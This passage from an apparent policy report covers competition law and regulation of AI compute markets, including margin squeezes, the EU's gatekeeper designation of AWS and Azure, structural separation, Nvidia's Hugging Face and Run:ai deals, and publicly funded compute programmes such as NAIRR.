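where p is the price of the model to its users, w is the rental price charged to rivals, and d is the owner's other costs. Here p is $4.00 and w + d is $4.50, so the owner fails. The test uses the owner's costs and ignores the rival's, so a badly run rival can't win by pointing to its losses. The owner could comply by cutting the rental price to $2.50, or by raising the price of its model to $4.50, which would help the rival at the expense of everyone who uses the model.

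A chip-hour earns the owner $1.50 in profit if it rents the chip out, but only $1.00 if its own unit uses it. When customers are waiting to pay $3.00, the owner therefore gives up the 50-cent shortfall on each hour its own unit uses, either to hurt the rival or because it expects its own model to earn more later. It gives up nothing if the chip would otherwise sit idle.

There is seldom a single outside price in practice, because large developers negotiate privately and their terms can include long commitments, advance payments, cloud credits and shares. Suppose the owner would rent to anyone for $2.40 an hour on a five-year commitment, and its own model unit plans five years ahead. With w at $2.40, the unit's costs are $3.90 and the owner passes the test by ten cents, while the rival that rents month by month still loses money. The regulator then has to judge whether a newcomer could ever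 have signed for five years.

Custom chips also make the test harder. If the owner's unit runs on chips that the owner designed and never rents out, w doesn't exist. The regulator could convert the chips into H100-equivalents and use the price of an H100, but the conversion is rough, and the error could easily exceed the margin in dispute. The owner may also have designed a cheaper chip, an efficiency that competition is supposed to reward. Google does rent its TPUs to outsiders, which provides a basis for comparison, but the contracts are private. Even p can be missing, for instance if the owner bundles its model with office software at no separate charge.

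A regulator can require a cloud provider's own AI unit to order computing through the same system as outside customers, at the same price and with the same wait. This avoids some of the calculations needed to check that customers are treated equally. BT, the former British telephone monopoly, accepted such a rule for parts of its network in 2005. The rule suits telephone lines, which are much alike, better than computing clusters that each developer wants built differently.

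### What American antitrust law offers a rival

In the United States a company can generally choose whom it deals with, even if it is a monopolist. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, traces the main exception to *Aspen Skiing*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Ski Co. owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, and for years it sold a joint pass with Highlands, the owner of the fourth, before pulling out. Highlands then tried to buy Ski Co.'s tickets for its own four-area pass, and offered vouchers redeemable for their full cash value, but Ski Co. refused both. These refusals suggested that Ski Co. was accepting a loss to harm its competitor.

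Later courts have kept the exception narrow. In *FTC v. Facebook*, a federal court required that the monopolist had previously dealt with the rival, voluntarily and presumably at a profit, and that it still sells the product to similar customers. The monopolist must also have given up short-term profit by refusing to deal, with no conceivable reason except an anticompetitive one.

A new developer that the cloud provider has never served fails the first of these requirements, and an existing customer will probably fail the last. Slawson imagines that Microsoft dominates the cloud and cuts off every AI developer except OpenAI while it has chips to spare. The developers would have an easy case. If Microsoft instead moved the chips to its own laboratory and its models improved substantially, they would have no case. Even if the models barely improved, Slawson thinks the developers would struggle,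 because a small improvement is a conceivable reason for cutting them off.

Chip shortages make such a case even harder, because an owner that can easily find another customer sacrifices little profit by refusing a rival.

American law isn't much help against a margin squeeze either. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals at wholesale doesn't break the law by leaving them too thin a margin, unless its retail prices are predatory. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, upheld a penalty for a margin squeeze in *Deutsche Telekom* (2010), and ruled in *TeliaSonera* (2011) that a squeeze can be illegal even if no regulation obliges the company to supply. A developer in the position of the rival above would therefore have a plausible complaint against a dominant cloud company under EU law, but a weak one under American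 law.

Slawson's remedy is *compute neutrality*, which would require new legislation. Regulators would make a compute supplier act in the interest of its compute division, as if it had no AI business to favour. In the numerical example, a neutral owner with customers waiting would rent out the chip-hour for a $1.50 profit instead of giving it to its own unit for $1.00. The regulator could ask whether a decision made commercial sense for the compute business alone, and would rely less on proving a predatory motive. The duty is lighter than a utility's because a neutral supplier could still charge whatever customers would pay.

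Slawson's other proposals include amending the Sherman Act (the main US monopoly law), limiting deals between compute suppliers and developers, and making developers disclose their training results. The disclosures would help an enforcer spot a compute owner that keeps training a model that has stopped improving when it could rent out the chips at a profit. This evidence would often be ambiguous, because a laboratory can spend months on an approach that looks wasteful until it works.

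### The EU designates AWS and Azure

The European Union has gone further than the United States. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the first cloud services to receive that status. The DMA gives gatekeepers a fixed list of duties, which apply without the Commission having to show that a company has abused its position.

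*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that companies usually qualify for designation by meeting numerical thresholds. A company qualifies if it has annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU or a market value of €75 billion, and its service has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users there, sustained over three years. Cloud services had avoided designation because providers sell them mostly through corporate contracts, which makes individual users hard to count.

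The Commission therefore used a qualitative test, with help from the Dutch competition authority. It asked whether each company has a significant impact on the EU market, whether its cloud is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and whether its position is entrenched. The evidence it could weigh included size, network effects, switching costs and vertical integration, according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). The June findings said that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in how customers choose a cloud. The Commission also thought that AWS and Azure were keeping much of the extra demand that AI creates.

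The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives its final findings on AWS and Azure, the EU's two largest clouds, which have led the market for nearly two decades. The Commission found that customers depend strongly on them because of their size and range, that proprietary technical features make it difficult to leave, and that heavy investment in AI reinforces both problems. In designating the services, the Commission did not accuse either company of breaking the law. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, which welcomed the June findings, goes further and accuses the companies of exploiting their dominance to extract money from European businesses and governments.

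Amazon and Microsoft have six months, until early June 2027, to comply. They must also report their changes and publish a summary, according to GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. AWS says it will appeal.

Kirkwood argues that two of the DMA's duties fit cloud services well. Article 6(6) forbids a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between software they reach through its service, which could help a customer run a competitor's model on AWS. Article 6(9) gives users continuous, real-time access to their data so they can take it elsewhere. Article 6(2) also looks useful, since it forbids a gatekeeper from using its business customers' non-public data to compete with them.

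Other articles of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) fit cloud services badly, because lawmakers wrote them for app stores, search engines and phones. Article 5(8) bans some forms of tying, but only between a gatekeeper's large platform services, so it may not cover a bundle of cloud services and an AI model. The interoperability duty in Article 6(7) covers only operating systems and virtual assistants. The most important gap is in Article 6(12), which requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms of access but applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks. The DMA therefore doesn't yet oblige Amazon to rent chips to a rival developer on the same terms as its own AI teams.

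The Commission could apply the DMA's fair-access rule to clouds without a new law, because the DMA lets it extend a duty from one kind of platform service to another. In November 2025 it opened a third investigation, into whether the DMA's duties suit the cloud, and The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) confirms that the investigation is still running.

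The designation leaves out Google. Microsoft complained in June, in a news report carried by Euronext, that ignoring the growing power of Google's cloud and its Gemini models would tilt the market. Google has about 14% of the world cloud market, against 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure, so leaving it out is defensible if the concern is European businesses' dependence on their cloud providers. It makes less sense if the concern is AI compute, since Google owns about a quarter of the world's total.

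### Switching rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's Data Act covers many cloud providers besides AWS and Azure. From 12 January 2027, they may not charge customers for switching to another provider, including for transferring data out. Until then, they may charge no more than the switch costs them. For basic infrastructure, the old provider must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results on the new service. For other services, the rules cover open interfaces and data export. The customer still pays ordinary service charges, any early termination penalty, and its own engineers.

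Those engineers can be the largest expense. GeekRadar gives the example of an online shop whose cloud makes a thumbnail whenever somebody uploads a product photo. The shop can copy every photo to a new cloud and still have a broken website, because the new storage has to trigger the thumbnail program, the program needs the right permissions, and somebody has to make sure failed jobs run again. Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that abolishing transfer fees is harmless but does little for competition, and that lawmakers should target how the largest clouds bundle their products.

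Fees for moving data out of a cloud are roughly negligible for developers who train on text. Fifteen trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes. At nine cents a gigabyte, a typical list price for smaller transfers, moving them all costs $5,400, which is trivial beside the cost of training a model on them. Moving a video archive a thousand times larger would cost $5.4 million, a significant expense for a small developer. Even if transfers were free, a developer that wants to leave would still need to find another provider with spare chips.

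In Britain, the inquiry group of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded its cloud investigation in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each took roughly 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that transfer fees and technical barriers discouraged switching. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms disadvantaged AWS and Google when their customers ran Microsoft software such as Windows Server. This finding is closer to the margin-squeeze problem than anything in the EU's designation, because Microsoft supplied an input to companies it competed with. The group recommended that the CMA investigate whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status", the British counterpart of the EU's gatekeeper status. The recommendation did not itself bind either company.

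### Investment, capture and shortages

Amazon says that the DMA designation will raise costs and deter investment, and that it duplicates the Data Act. The investment objection is strongest against rate regulation. Suppose a new data centre has an even chance of returning 30% or losing 10%, for an expected return of 10%. If a regulator caps the return at 12% but leaves the owner to bear any loss, the expected return falls to 1% and a sensible company won't build. Traditional utilities often accepted capped returns in exchange for a protected territory and fairly certain demand, which nobody is offering cloud companies.

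Sitaraman replies that utility law was also meant to speed up construction, and that reliable service at fair prices encourages investment by the businesses that depend on it. Narechania and Sitaraman add that the current market also deters investment, because a start-up may not find backers if its cloud provider is likely to copy its product. These effects are real, but neither solves the problem of a capped return on a risky asset. A non-discrimination duty avoids that problem, since the owner can charge a high price as long as everyone pays it. But if the duty binds only companies that rent out compute, an owner can escape it by keeping all its chips for itself, which leaves less compute for anyone to rent.

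Critics of utility regulation also warn of *regulatory capture*, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it oversees. One good example is the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it in 1887 to restrain the railways, extended its authority to trucking in 1935, and had to loosen the commission's control in 1980 after it had protected established hauliers from newcomers for decades. Sitaraman answers that utility law has several goals, some of which are supposed to benefit businesses, so a company's gain isn't proof of capture. This is right, but it doesn't explain how to keep a cloud regulator independent of a few very rich companies. Narechania and Sitaraman make a better argument that waiting to regulate gives AI companies longer to build political power, which would weaken any later regulation.

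The most practical difficulty is defining equal terms when there aren't enough chips. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, points out that compute is already rationed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has written that compute will always be finite and has promised most of it to "people's individual goals", but under that plan the companies decide how to divide it. Goodman prefers public rules, including non-discrimination duties and common-carrier duties, which oblige a provider to serve all comers.

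An equal-terms rule must still specify how to ration chips when demand exceeds supply. Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 chips. Its own model unit and a rival each want 80,000, and a small developer wants 40,000. If each gets the same fraction of its request, they receive 40,000, 40,000 and 20,000. But if the rival falsely claims to need 160,000, it gets about 57,000, and next time everyone exaggerates. An auction would stop the exaggeration, because bidders must pay for what they request. But it works badly when one bidder is the provider's own unit, whose payment goes back to the parent company. First come, first served favours customers who reserved capacity years ago.

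Long reservations complicate all of these methods. Anthropic's contract for all of Colossus 1 leaves no room there for another customer. Cancelling such contracts would frighten the lenders who finance data centres, while exempting the contracts would leave much of the best compute outside the rule. A regulator could also require owners to offer long reservations to everyone on the same terms. That would help large developers, but few start-ups could make the commitment.

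## Separating ownership and reviewing mergers and investments

A cloud company that must offer all customers equal terms still has a reason to treat rival developers badly if it sells its own AI models. *Structural separation* removes that reason by forbidding the owner of an input to compete in the markets that depend on it. A government can also prevent such conflicts of interest by reviewing mergers and investments before companies complete them.

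### Where to draw the line

Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, would separate the cloud from everything built on it, so that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each rent out compute or develop models, but not both. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists other possible separations: making large technology companies give up their cloud businesses entirely, keeping model developers out of related markets, or barring chip designers from investing in developers.

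Which companies have to change depends on which businesses the rule separates. A ban on combining clouds with models would also apply to SpaceXAI, which rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic while training competing models, but not to a developer that builds data centres only for itself. A ban on combining chips with clouds would apply to Google and Amazon but largely not affect Nvidia. The same conflict of interest exists further up the supply chain. Bologa notes that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is reportedly investigating Arm, which controls essential processor blueprints and now also competes in data-centre chips.

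A simple ban could also shrink the supply of compute for rent. Google could obey it by closing its rental business and keeping every chip for its Gemini models, and Anthropic would lose a major supplier. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to order Google to sell or spin off its cloud as a working business.

### How to split a company

A *line-of-business ban* prohibits a company from carrying on an activity, so the company must close it, sell it or never start it. A *divestiture* order goes further by requiring the company to file a plan that assigns every asset either to the business it will keep or to the one it must give up. A court or regulator approves the plan and sets a deadline. The company then sells the second business or spins it off by giving its own shareholders shares in a new company. A monitor usually checks that the two businesses stop sharing staff and information, and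 the order forbids them to merge again.

A spin-off leaves the same people owning both companies at first. After the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller held shares in all the successor companies. The conflict of interest from this shared ownership fades only as shareholders sell their shares.

Chips would be the hardest asset to divide when breaking up an AI company. Google uses its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents for cloud customers, Gemini, search and YouTube. If they all went to the new cloud company, Google DeepMind would have to rent computing power from it, and its parent would want a long lease on the best chips before agreeing to the separation. A ten-year lease on favourable terms would restore much of Google DeepMind's preferential access, so the separation order would have to limit such leases too.

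### Railways, banks and telephones

In 1906 the US Congress forbade railways to carry most goods that they had produced or owned. It was mainly targeting railways that owned coal mines and could make it hard for independent mines to reach customers. Three years later the Supreme Court held that a railway could still haul coal for a mining company in which it owned shares. Railways could therefore keep their mines by holding them through subsidiaries, and the courts took more than a decade to restrict this practice. Cloud companies could avoid a ban on developing models in the same way if the ban ignored shareholdings.

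The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 made American banks choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. One fear was that a bank would sell the public bad bonds issued by companies that owed the bank money. The economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan later found that, among bonds issued before the Act, those underwritten by banks' affiliates defaulted less often than similar bonds underwritten by independent investment houses. The conflict of interest therefore probably did less damage than Congress believed. Congress repealed most of the separation in 1999. *After the AI Crash* (2026) nevertheless calls for a "Glass-Steagall for AI".

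The break-up of AT&T is the most encouraging precedent. The company owned most of America's local telephone lines, and the government accused it of using them against competitors in long-distance calls and equipment. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local networks at the start of 1984. They became seven regional companies, which the settlement barred from offering long-distance service and making equipment. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from around 90% to below 60% in about a decade. The split was only part of the reason, because the local companies also had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by roughly a fifth after the break-up, mainly because of inventors outside AT&T and the companies split from it.

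The split also required a federal judge to spend twelve years ruling on what the regional companies could do, and they filed hundreds of requests for exceptions. The companies kept their local monopolies, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T and took its name.

### What changes when the owner has no model to favour

In the earlier example of foreclosure during a chip shortage, a cloud owner gave up $0.6 billion a year by turning away a rival developer and gained $2 billion from the customers who switched to its own model.

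After a split, that $2 billion would go to a different company. The cloud owner would lose $0.6 billion by refusing the rival and gain nothing. It would also have no reason to send the rival older chips or answer its repair calls slowly, so no inspector would have to catch it doing so. Under an equal-terms duty, the owner could still gain the $2 billion by disadvantaging the rival, and the regulator would have to find each act of discrimination. Sitaraman and Narechania think separation is easier to administer because an official only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. The telephone case suggests that this is true of obvious violations but much less true of borderline cases. For instance, if a cloud company sold a small model for managing databases, somebody would have to decide whether that put it in the forbidden business.

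Separation doesn't reduce the cloud owner's power over price. It can still overcharge everyone, and it may favour its biggest tenant.

Separating ownership can even raise prices when both companies have market power, because each adds its own margin. In an invented example, demand for a model is 10 − p units, where p is its price in dollars, and the compute for each unit costs $2. An integrated monopolist maximises (p − 2)(10 − p) by charging $6, and sells four units. If one monopolist owns the cloud and another owns the model, the cloud's most profitable price is $6 and the developer's is then $8, so customers buy only two units. This hurts customers and also cuts the companies' total profit from $16 to $12. Competition between developers removes the second margin and brings the price back to $6. This objection to separation is therefore weak as long as several good models compete on the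 same cloud.

The loss of joint design of chips and models may be more serious. Google started work on its TPU in 2013, when its engineers worried that speech recognition would overwhelm its data centres. They knew which calculations their own networks needed and left out most of what an ordinary processor does. In 2017 they reported that the first TPU ran trained networks 15 to 30 times as fast as contemporary processors. Separate companies can cooperate by contract, and Anthropic has helped Amazon develop its Trainium chips. But Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so the two aren't fully independent. A developer has to reveal its plans for future models to get a chip that suits them, and it might say less to a supplier that also served its competitors.

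A split would also cut laboratories off from their parent companies' money, such as the search advertising revenue that pays for Google DeepMind's chips. This strengthens ICLE's warning about losing OpenAI's strongest challengers, but it doesn't refute the case for separation.

### Investments that tie developers to suppliers

A supplier can have a stake in a developer without owning it. In the example above, a cloud owner with a fraction θ of the favoured developer's shares gains θ × $2 billion from refusing the rival, and refusal is profitable if θ is above 30%. If the owner couldn't find other tenants for the chips, refusal would cost all $3 billion of its yearly profit from the rival, and no stake would be large enough to offset the loss. A minority investment can therefore restore some of the incentive that separation removes, especially during a shortage, when other tenants are easier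 to find.

In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on three partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. Using information the agency had ordered the companies to hand over, staff found that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers, rights to part of their revenue, and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could leave other developers short of compute and engineers, make it more costly for the partnered developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies confidential information about models and customers. They did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

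A cloud company's investment in an AI developer can cost less than it appears to if the developer spends the money on the company's compute. Suppose the company invests $10 billion and the developer must spend $8 billion of it on the company's chips. If that compute costs $4 billion to provide, the company makes $4 billion on the sale and pays a net $6 billion for a $10 billion stake. It saves this money only if the chips would otherwise have sat idle. If other customers would have paid the same $8 billion, the company gives up that income and the stake costs the full $10 billion. Either way, the developer gets chips it might not have been able to finance, and its competitors have less capacity available to buy.

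Exclusivity has loosened since the FTC report. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, and later had a right of first refusal over OpenAI's new compute. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, but it kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, which committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Chip companies have also become important investors. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion and up to $5 billion, respectively, in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. AMD instead gave its customer OpenAI the right to buy up to about 10% of AMD at a nominal price, in stages, as OpenAI installs AMD's chips. That deal may help competition, because it gives a large customer a reason to help Nvidia's main challenger succeed. The developers now depend on several suppliers instead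 of one, which weakens each supplier's hold over them, although the same few companies are on both sides of the contracts.

American policy has become less favourable to intervention. The government's AI Action Plan suggests that the FTC review its investigations and orders and seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. The antitrust agencies have also lost a source of information about mergers. ACT (2026), an industry group, reports that a federal court in Texas struck down new rules for the form that companies file before a large merger in February 2026. The rules had added about 20 categories of material to the form and raised the average time to complete it from 37 hours to 105.

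Some deals are never filed for merger review. *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026) describes the *reverse acquihire*, in which a large company takes a start-up's people and technology but leaves the corporate shell behind. In a $20 billion deal, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a designer of AI chips, and hired its top executives. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the US Justice Department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review. The law would deal with such cases better if review depended on what the buyer ends up controlling rather than on whether it bought the company.

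### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models and datasets, for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) calculates that this is about 86 times the company's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million, and concludes that Nvidia is paying for a strategic position. According to StorageReview, Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets and has over 18 million users. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

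The concern is that Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, would control the site where developers choose models. It could make sure that new models run best on its own hardware, release tools for rival chips late, or steer users towards clouds that use its products. It might also learn from download patterns which models and competing chips are gaining popularity. Each step would give developers more reason to stay with CUDA, the Nvidia software that already makes it expensive to change chips. Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate. They fear, Bologa reports, that Europe could use open models to escape its dependence on a few model developers and end up dependent on one chip company.

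Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports the company's statement that developers won't have to use its hardware, but Nvidia could still make its own hardware the easiest choice. Regulators also can't enforce the promise unless they make it a binding condition. A useful condition would cover when rival chipmakers get technical access, how the site ranks models, and who inside Nvidia can see usage data. An outside monitor would check that Nvidia complies.

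Regulators responded differently to two earlier deals. In 2018 the European Commission let Microsoft buy GitHub, where programmers share code, partly because programmers would leave if Microsoft closed the site to competing tools. But Nvidia abandoned a $40 billion purchase of Arm in 2022, after the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from controlling designs that its competitors relied on. Hugging Face is more like GitHub in one important way, because anyone can copy an open model to another site. Changing the habits of 18 million users and replacing the software built around the platform would be much harder. The risk that an owner would shut out competitors completely therefore seems small, but gradual favouritism seems considerably more likely.

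According to Stan, the Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals. A longer investigation also covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it has pressured chip buyers. Nvidia is meanwhile negotiating to buy or invest more in Reflection AI, which makes open models.

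European law may offer a broader argument against the deal. On 9 September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to stop the hotel website Booking from buying the flight agency eTraveli, although the two barely compete. Schrepel (2026), in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, explains that a merger can now be unlawful because it preserves a weak market, even if it adds only a few tenths of a percentage point to the buyer's share. Regulators could argue that Hugging Face would help Nvidia keep its lead in chips. Schrepel considers the ruling narrow, and Booking can still appeal.

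### The turnover gap and the Run:ai case

The United States requires companies to report most acquisitions above a certain price, a little over $130 million in 2026. The EU's test depends on sales, so an AI company can be very valuable and influential and still be too small for an automatic review in Brussels. The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about €129 million. It could meet an alternative test, which requires over €100 million in the EU and more than €25 million in each of three member states, only if more than three-quarters of its sales were European.

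National authorities can fill part of the gap. Germany and Austria also have thresholds based on a deal's price, which apply if the target does enough business in the country. Other countries have *call-in powers*, which let an authority demand notification of a merger below its usual thresholds. Under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, a national authority can then ask the Commission to take over the review. The merger must affect trade between member states and threaten to significantly affect competition in the country that makes the request, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *EU merger control and Article 22*.

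The dispute over Run:ai will determine whether call-in powers can support such a request. Run:ai was an Israeli start-up whose software divides a pool of AI chips among many computing jobs. In 2024, Nvidia agreed to buy it for a reported $700 million. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, so the purchase fell below both the EU and Italian thresholds for merger notification. Italy's competition authority used its call-in power, which gives companies 30 days to notify a deal or face a fine, and then referred the case to Brussels.

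A month or so earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in *Illumina v Commission* that a national authority can't refer a merger that it has no power to review itself. The Commission believed that Italy could review the purchase under its call-in power, so it took the case and approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024. *European Commission*, a statement from the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, criticised the decision and called for much tougher treatment of Nvidia's position in chips. The Commission had approved the purchase because it thought that Run:ai had no significant market position and that customers had good alternatives. Those reasons may not help Nvidia with Hugging Face, because it is harder to say the same of the leading platform for open models.

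Nvidia sued anyway, objecting to "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers", according to the summary of its application on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Companies want to know before they sign a deal whether they will need approval, which is difficult when an authority can decide afterwards whether to review it. At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged the call-in before Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*).

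The General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026, and the losing side can appeal. The news service MLex reports that nine EU countries have call-in powers and 12 more plan to adopt them. If Nvidia wins, those countries could still review a merger themselves, but the Commission couldn't combine their cases on this basis, so a company might face several investigations at once. The Commission has won a similar case about a brewery in Luxembourg, but this is weak evidence about the Nvidia ruling, because Luxembourg had no merger law of its own and Article 22 was written with such countries in mind.

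### Buying weak companies in a slump

Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a collapse in AI investment like those in the railway industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railway construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and spending in the early 1870s peaked at nearly 5% of national output, according to Fortune (2026). A financial panic in 1873 bankrupted many lines. About three decades later, seven groups of financiers held two-thirds of American track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

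The comparison is plausible because the companies building data centres have unequal resources. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses, while neoclouds borrow against contracts with a few tenants and many developers depend on new investment. If demand fell, a developer might stop paying its cloud provider, the provider would default, and its lenders would sell the data centre to whoever had cash. A chipmaker that had invested in the developer and lent it money to buy the chipmaker's products would lose on both its stake and its sales. The largest companies are also at risk. West (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cites a Morgan Stanley projection that large technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash.

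Under the *failing-firm defence*, American competition agencies may accept an otherwise harmful merger if the target can't pay its debts, can't reorganise in bankruptcy and has looked in good faith for a less harmful buyer. The reasoning is that if the company would close anyway, blocking the sale preserves no competition and loses whatever the buyer would have kept running. Founders and investors also take more risks if they know they can sell a struggling business. AEI, a free-market research institute, argues that economists who judge competition by counting competitors have causation backwards, because innovation creates market structure.

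The argument for letting a dominant company rescue a failing business is stronger for a laboratory than for a data centre, because a research team scatters within weeks once salaries stop. Chips and power connections stay in place, and a new owner can buy them cheaply in bankruptcy and charge lower rents than the previous owner. An authority that expected a slump could therefore insist on a proper search for other buyers of data centres, even if lenders recovered less, and decide faster when the main asset is people. *After the AI Crash* proposes that the government turn stranded data centres into a public cloud, which would keep them running without adding to the holdings of the five largest owners.

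## Publicly funded compute and how it is allocated

Turning bankrupt data centres into a public cloud would be a new source of *public compute*, meaning computing capacity that the state pays for or organises, and allocates by public rules. Governments already provide it by buying machines, passing on capacity that companies donate or rent to them, giving out vouchers, or paying part of the hourly price. Universities have used public supercomputers for decades, mostly to simulate things like weather and materials. Politicians now also want public compute to support research that AI companies don't control, to help start-ups compete with those companies, and perhaps to give the public an advanced AI system of its own.

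### Who pays, who owns and who decides

When a government buys a supercomputer, taxpayers bear the loss in value as the chips age, and a public body chooses the users. The European Union does this through EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries that buys supercomputers and places them in national computing centres. Britain paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Public ownership is most valuable when compute is scarce, because richer customers can't outbid researchers for time on the machine. The main drawback is delay, since planning and building a supercomputer can take longer than a generation of chips lasts.

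The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), combines federally funded machines with computing, software and model access donated by companies. Donations cost taxpayers little, but companies can stop giving them. A government that rents capacity pays close to the market price, but can rely on the contract until it expires.

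A voucher lets the user choose the supplier. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund works much like one, paying up to two-thirds of a small company's bill from a Canadian cloud provider and half from a foreign one. A fixed sum buys less when prices rise, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had gone up by about 30% that year. A rise of that size, from $2.50 to $3.25 an hour, would reduce what $100,000 buys from 40,000 hours to fewer than 31,000.

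India subsidises the hourly price of renting chips from cloud companies. Companies bid to supply each type of chip, the lowest qualifying bid sets the price, and other companies can join if they match it. Approved users order through a government portal, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost. Because users pay the rest, they have less reason to ask for more than they need. However, a poor university department may not afford its share.

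| Design | Who pays | Who owns the chips | Who chooses the users | What users may do with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned (EuroHPC, UK) | Taxpayers | A public body or university | Expert reviewers or officials | Academics usually publish; companies can usually keep results private |
| Donated (part of NAIRR) | The donor, with taxpayers funding coordination | The donor | Expert reviewers, then a committee that includes donors | Must share them openly |
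| Voucher (Canada) | Government and user | A cloud company | Officials | Usually keep them |
| Subsidised price (India) | Government and user | A cloud company | Officials | Usually keep them |

### One request through NAIRR

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives applicants an example of a good request. A team plans 200 training runs to test different versions of a model, and knows from earlier work that each run takes about 500 hours on an Nvidia A100, the chip that preceded the H100. The team splits the work between two machines. It requests 50,000 *GPU-hours* (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) at Purdue University, enough to keep about six chips busy for a year, and 25,000 hours on Voyager, a San Diego system with Intel's AI processors.

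Applicants to NAIRR must work through an organisation based in the United States, though most resources don't require US citizenship. They submit a three-page proposal covering the scientific goal, the computing estimate, the help they need and the team's experience. At least two experts review whether the project fits NAIRR's priorities and needs its machines, and whether the team could start immediately.

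The reviewers also check the arithmetic, which matters because users pay nothing and could easily ask for too much. Michael and Middelkoop contrast the good request with a weak one for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four A100s per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants mention only earlier experiments that took 1,000 or 2,000 hours and never explain how they got from those figures to the amount they requested.

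A matching committee then assigns approved projects to machines. Every organisation that supplies resources, including the companies, has a representative on it. If the chosen machine is too busy, the committee can reduce the request or move the project elsewhere, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to hide their proposal from the companies, as Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) explain in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*.

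Requests that arrive by the 15th of a month typically get an answer by the end of the next month, though Dahan and colleagues allow for up to three months, plus one to three weeks to set up access. The team then has a year to use its hours, and must report on its progress and make its results openly available. A quicker route for small trials gives a team one resource for up to three months and takes at most two weeks to approve.

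A project can also ask for model access instead of chips. Michael and Middelkoop's other good example is a website with about a million users a month that wants to answer their questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It expects to need 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month, and asks for $16,000 to cover a year. (The applicants put the monthly cost at $1,335, but it is $1,375 at the prices they quote.) The grant would let a public service offer AI to many people, but when the year ended the service would depend on OpenAI's product and have to find another way to pay for it.

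### What the pilot has delivered

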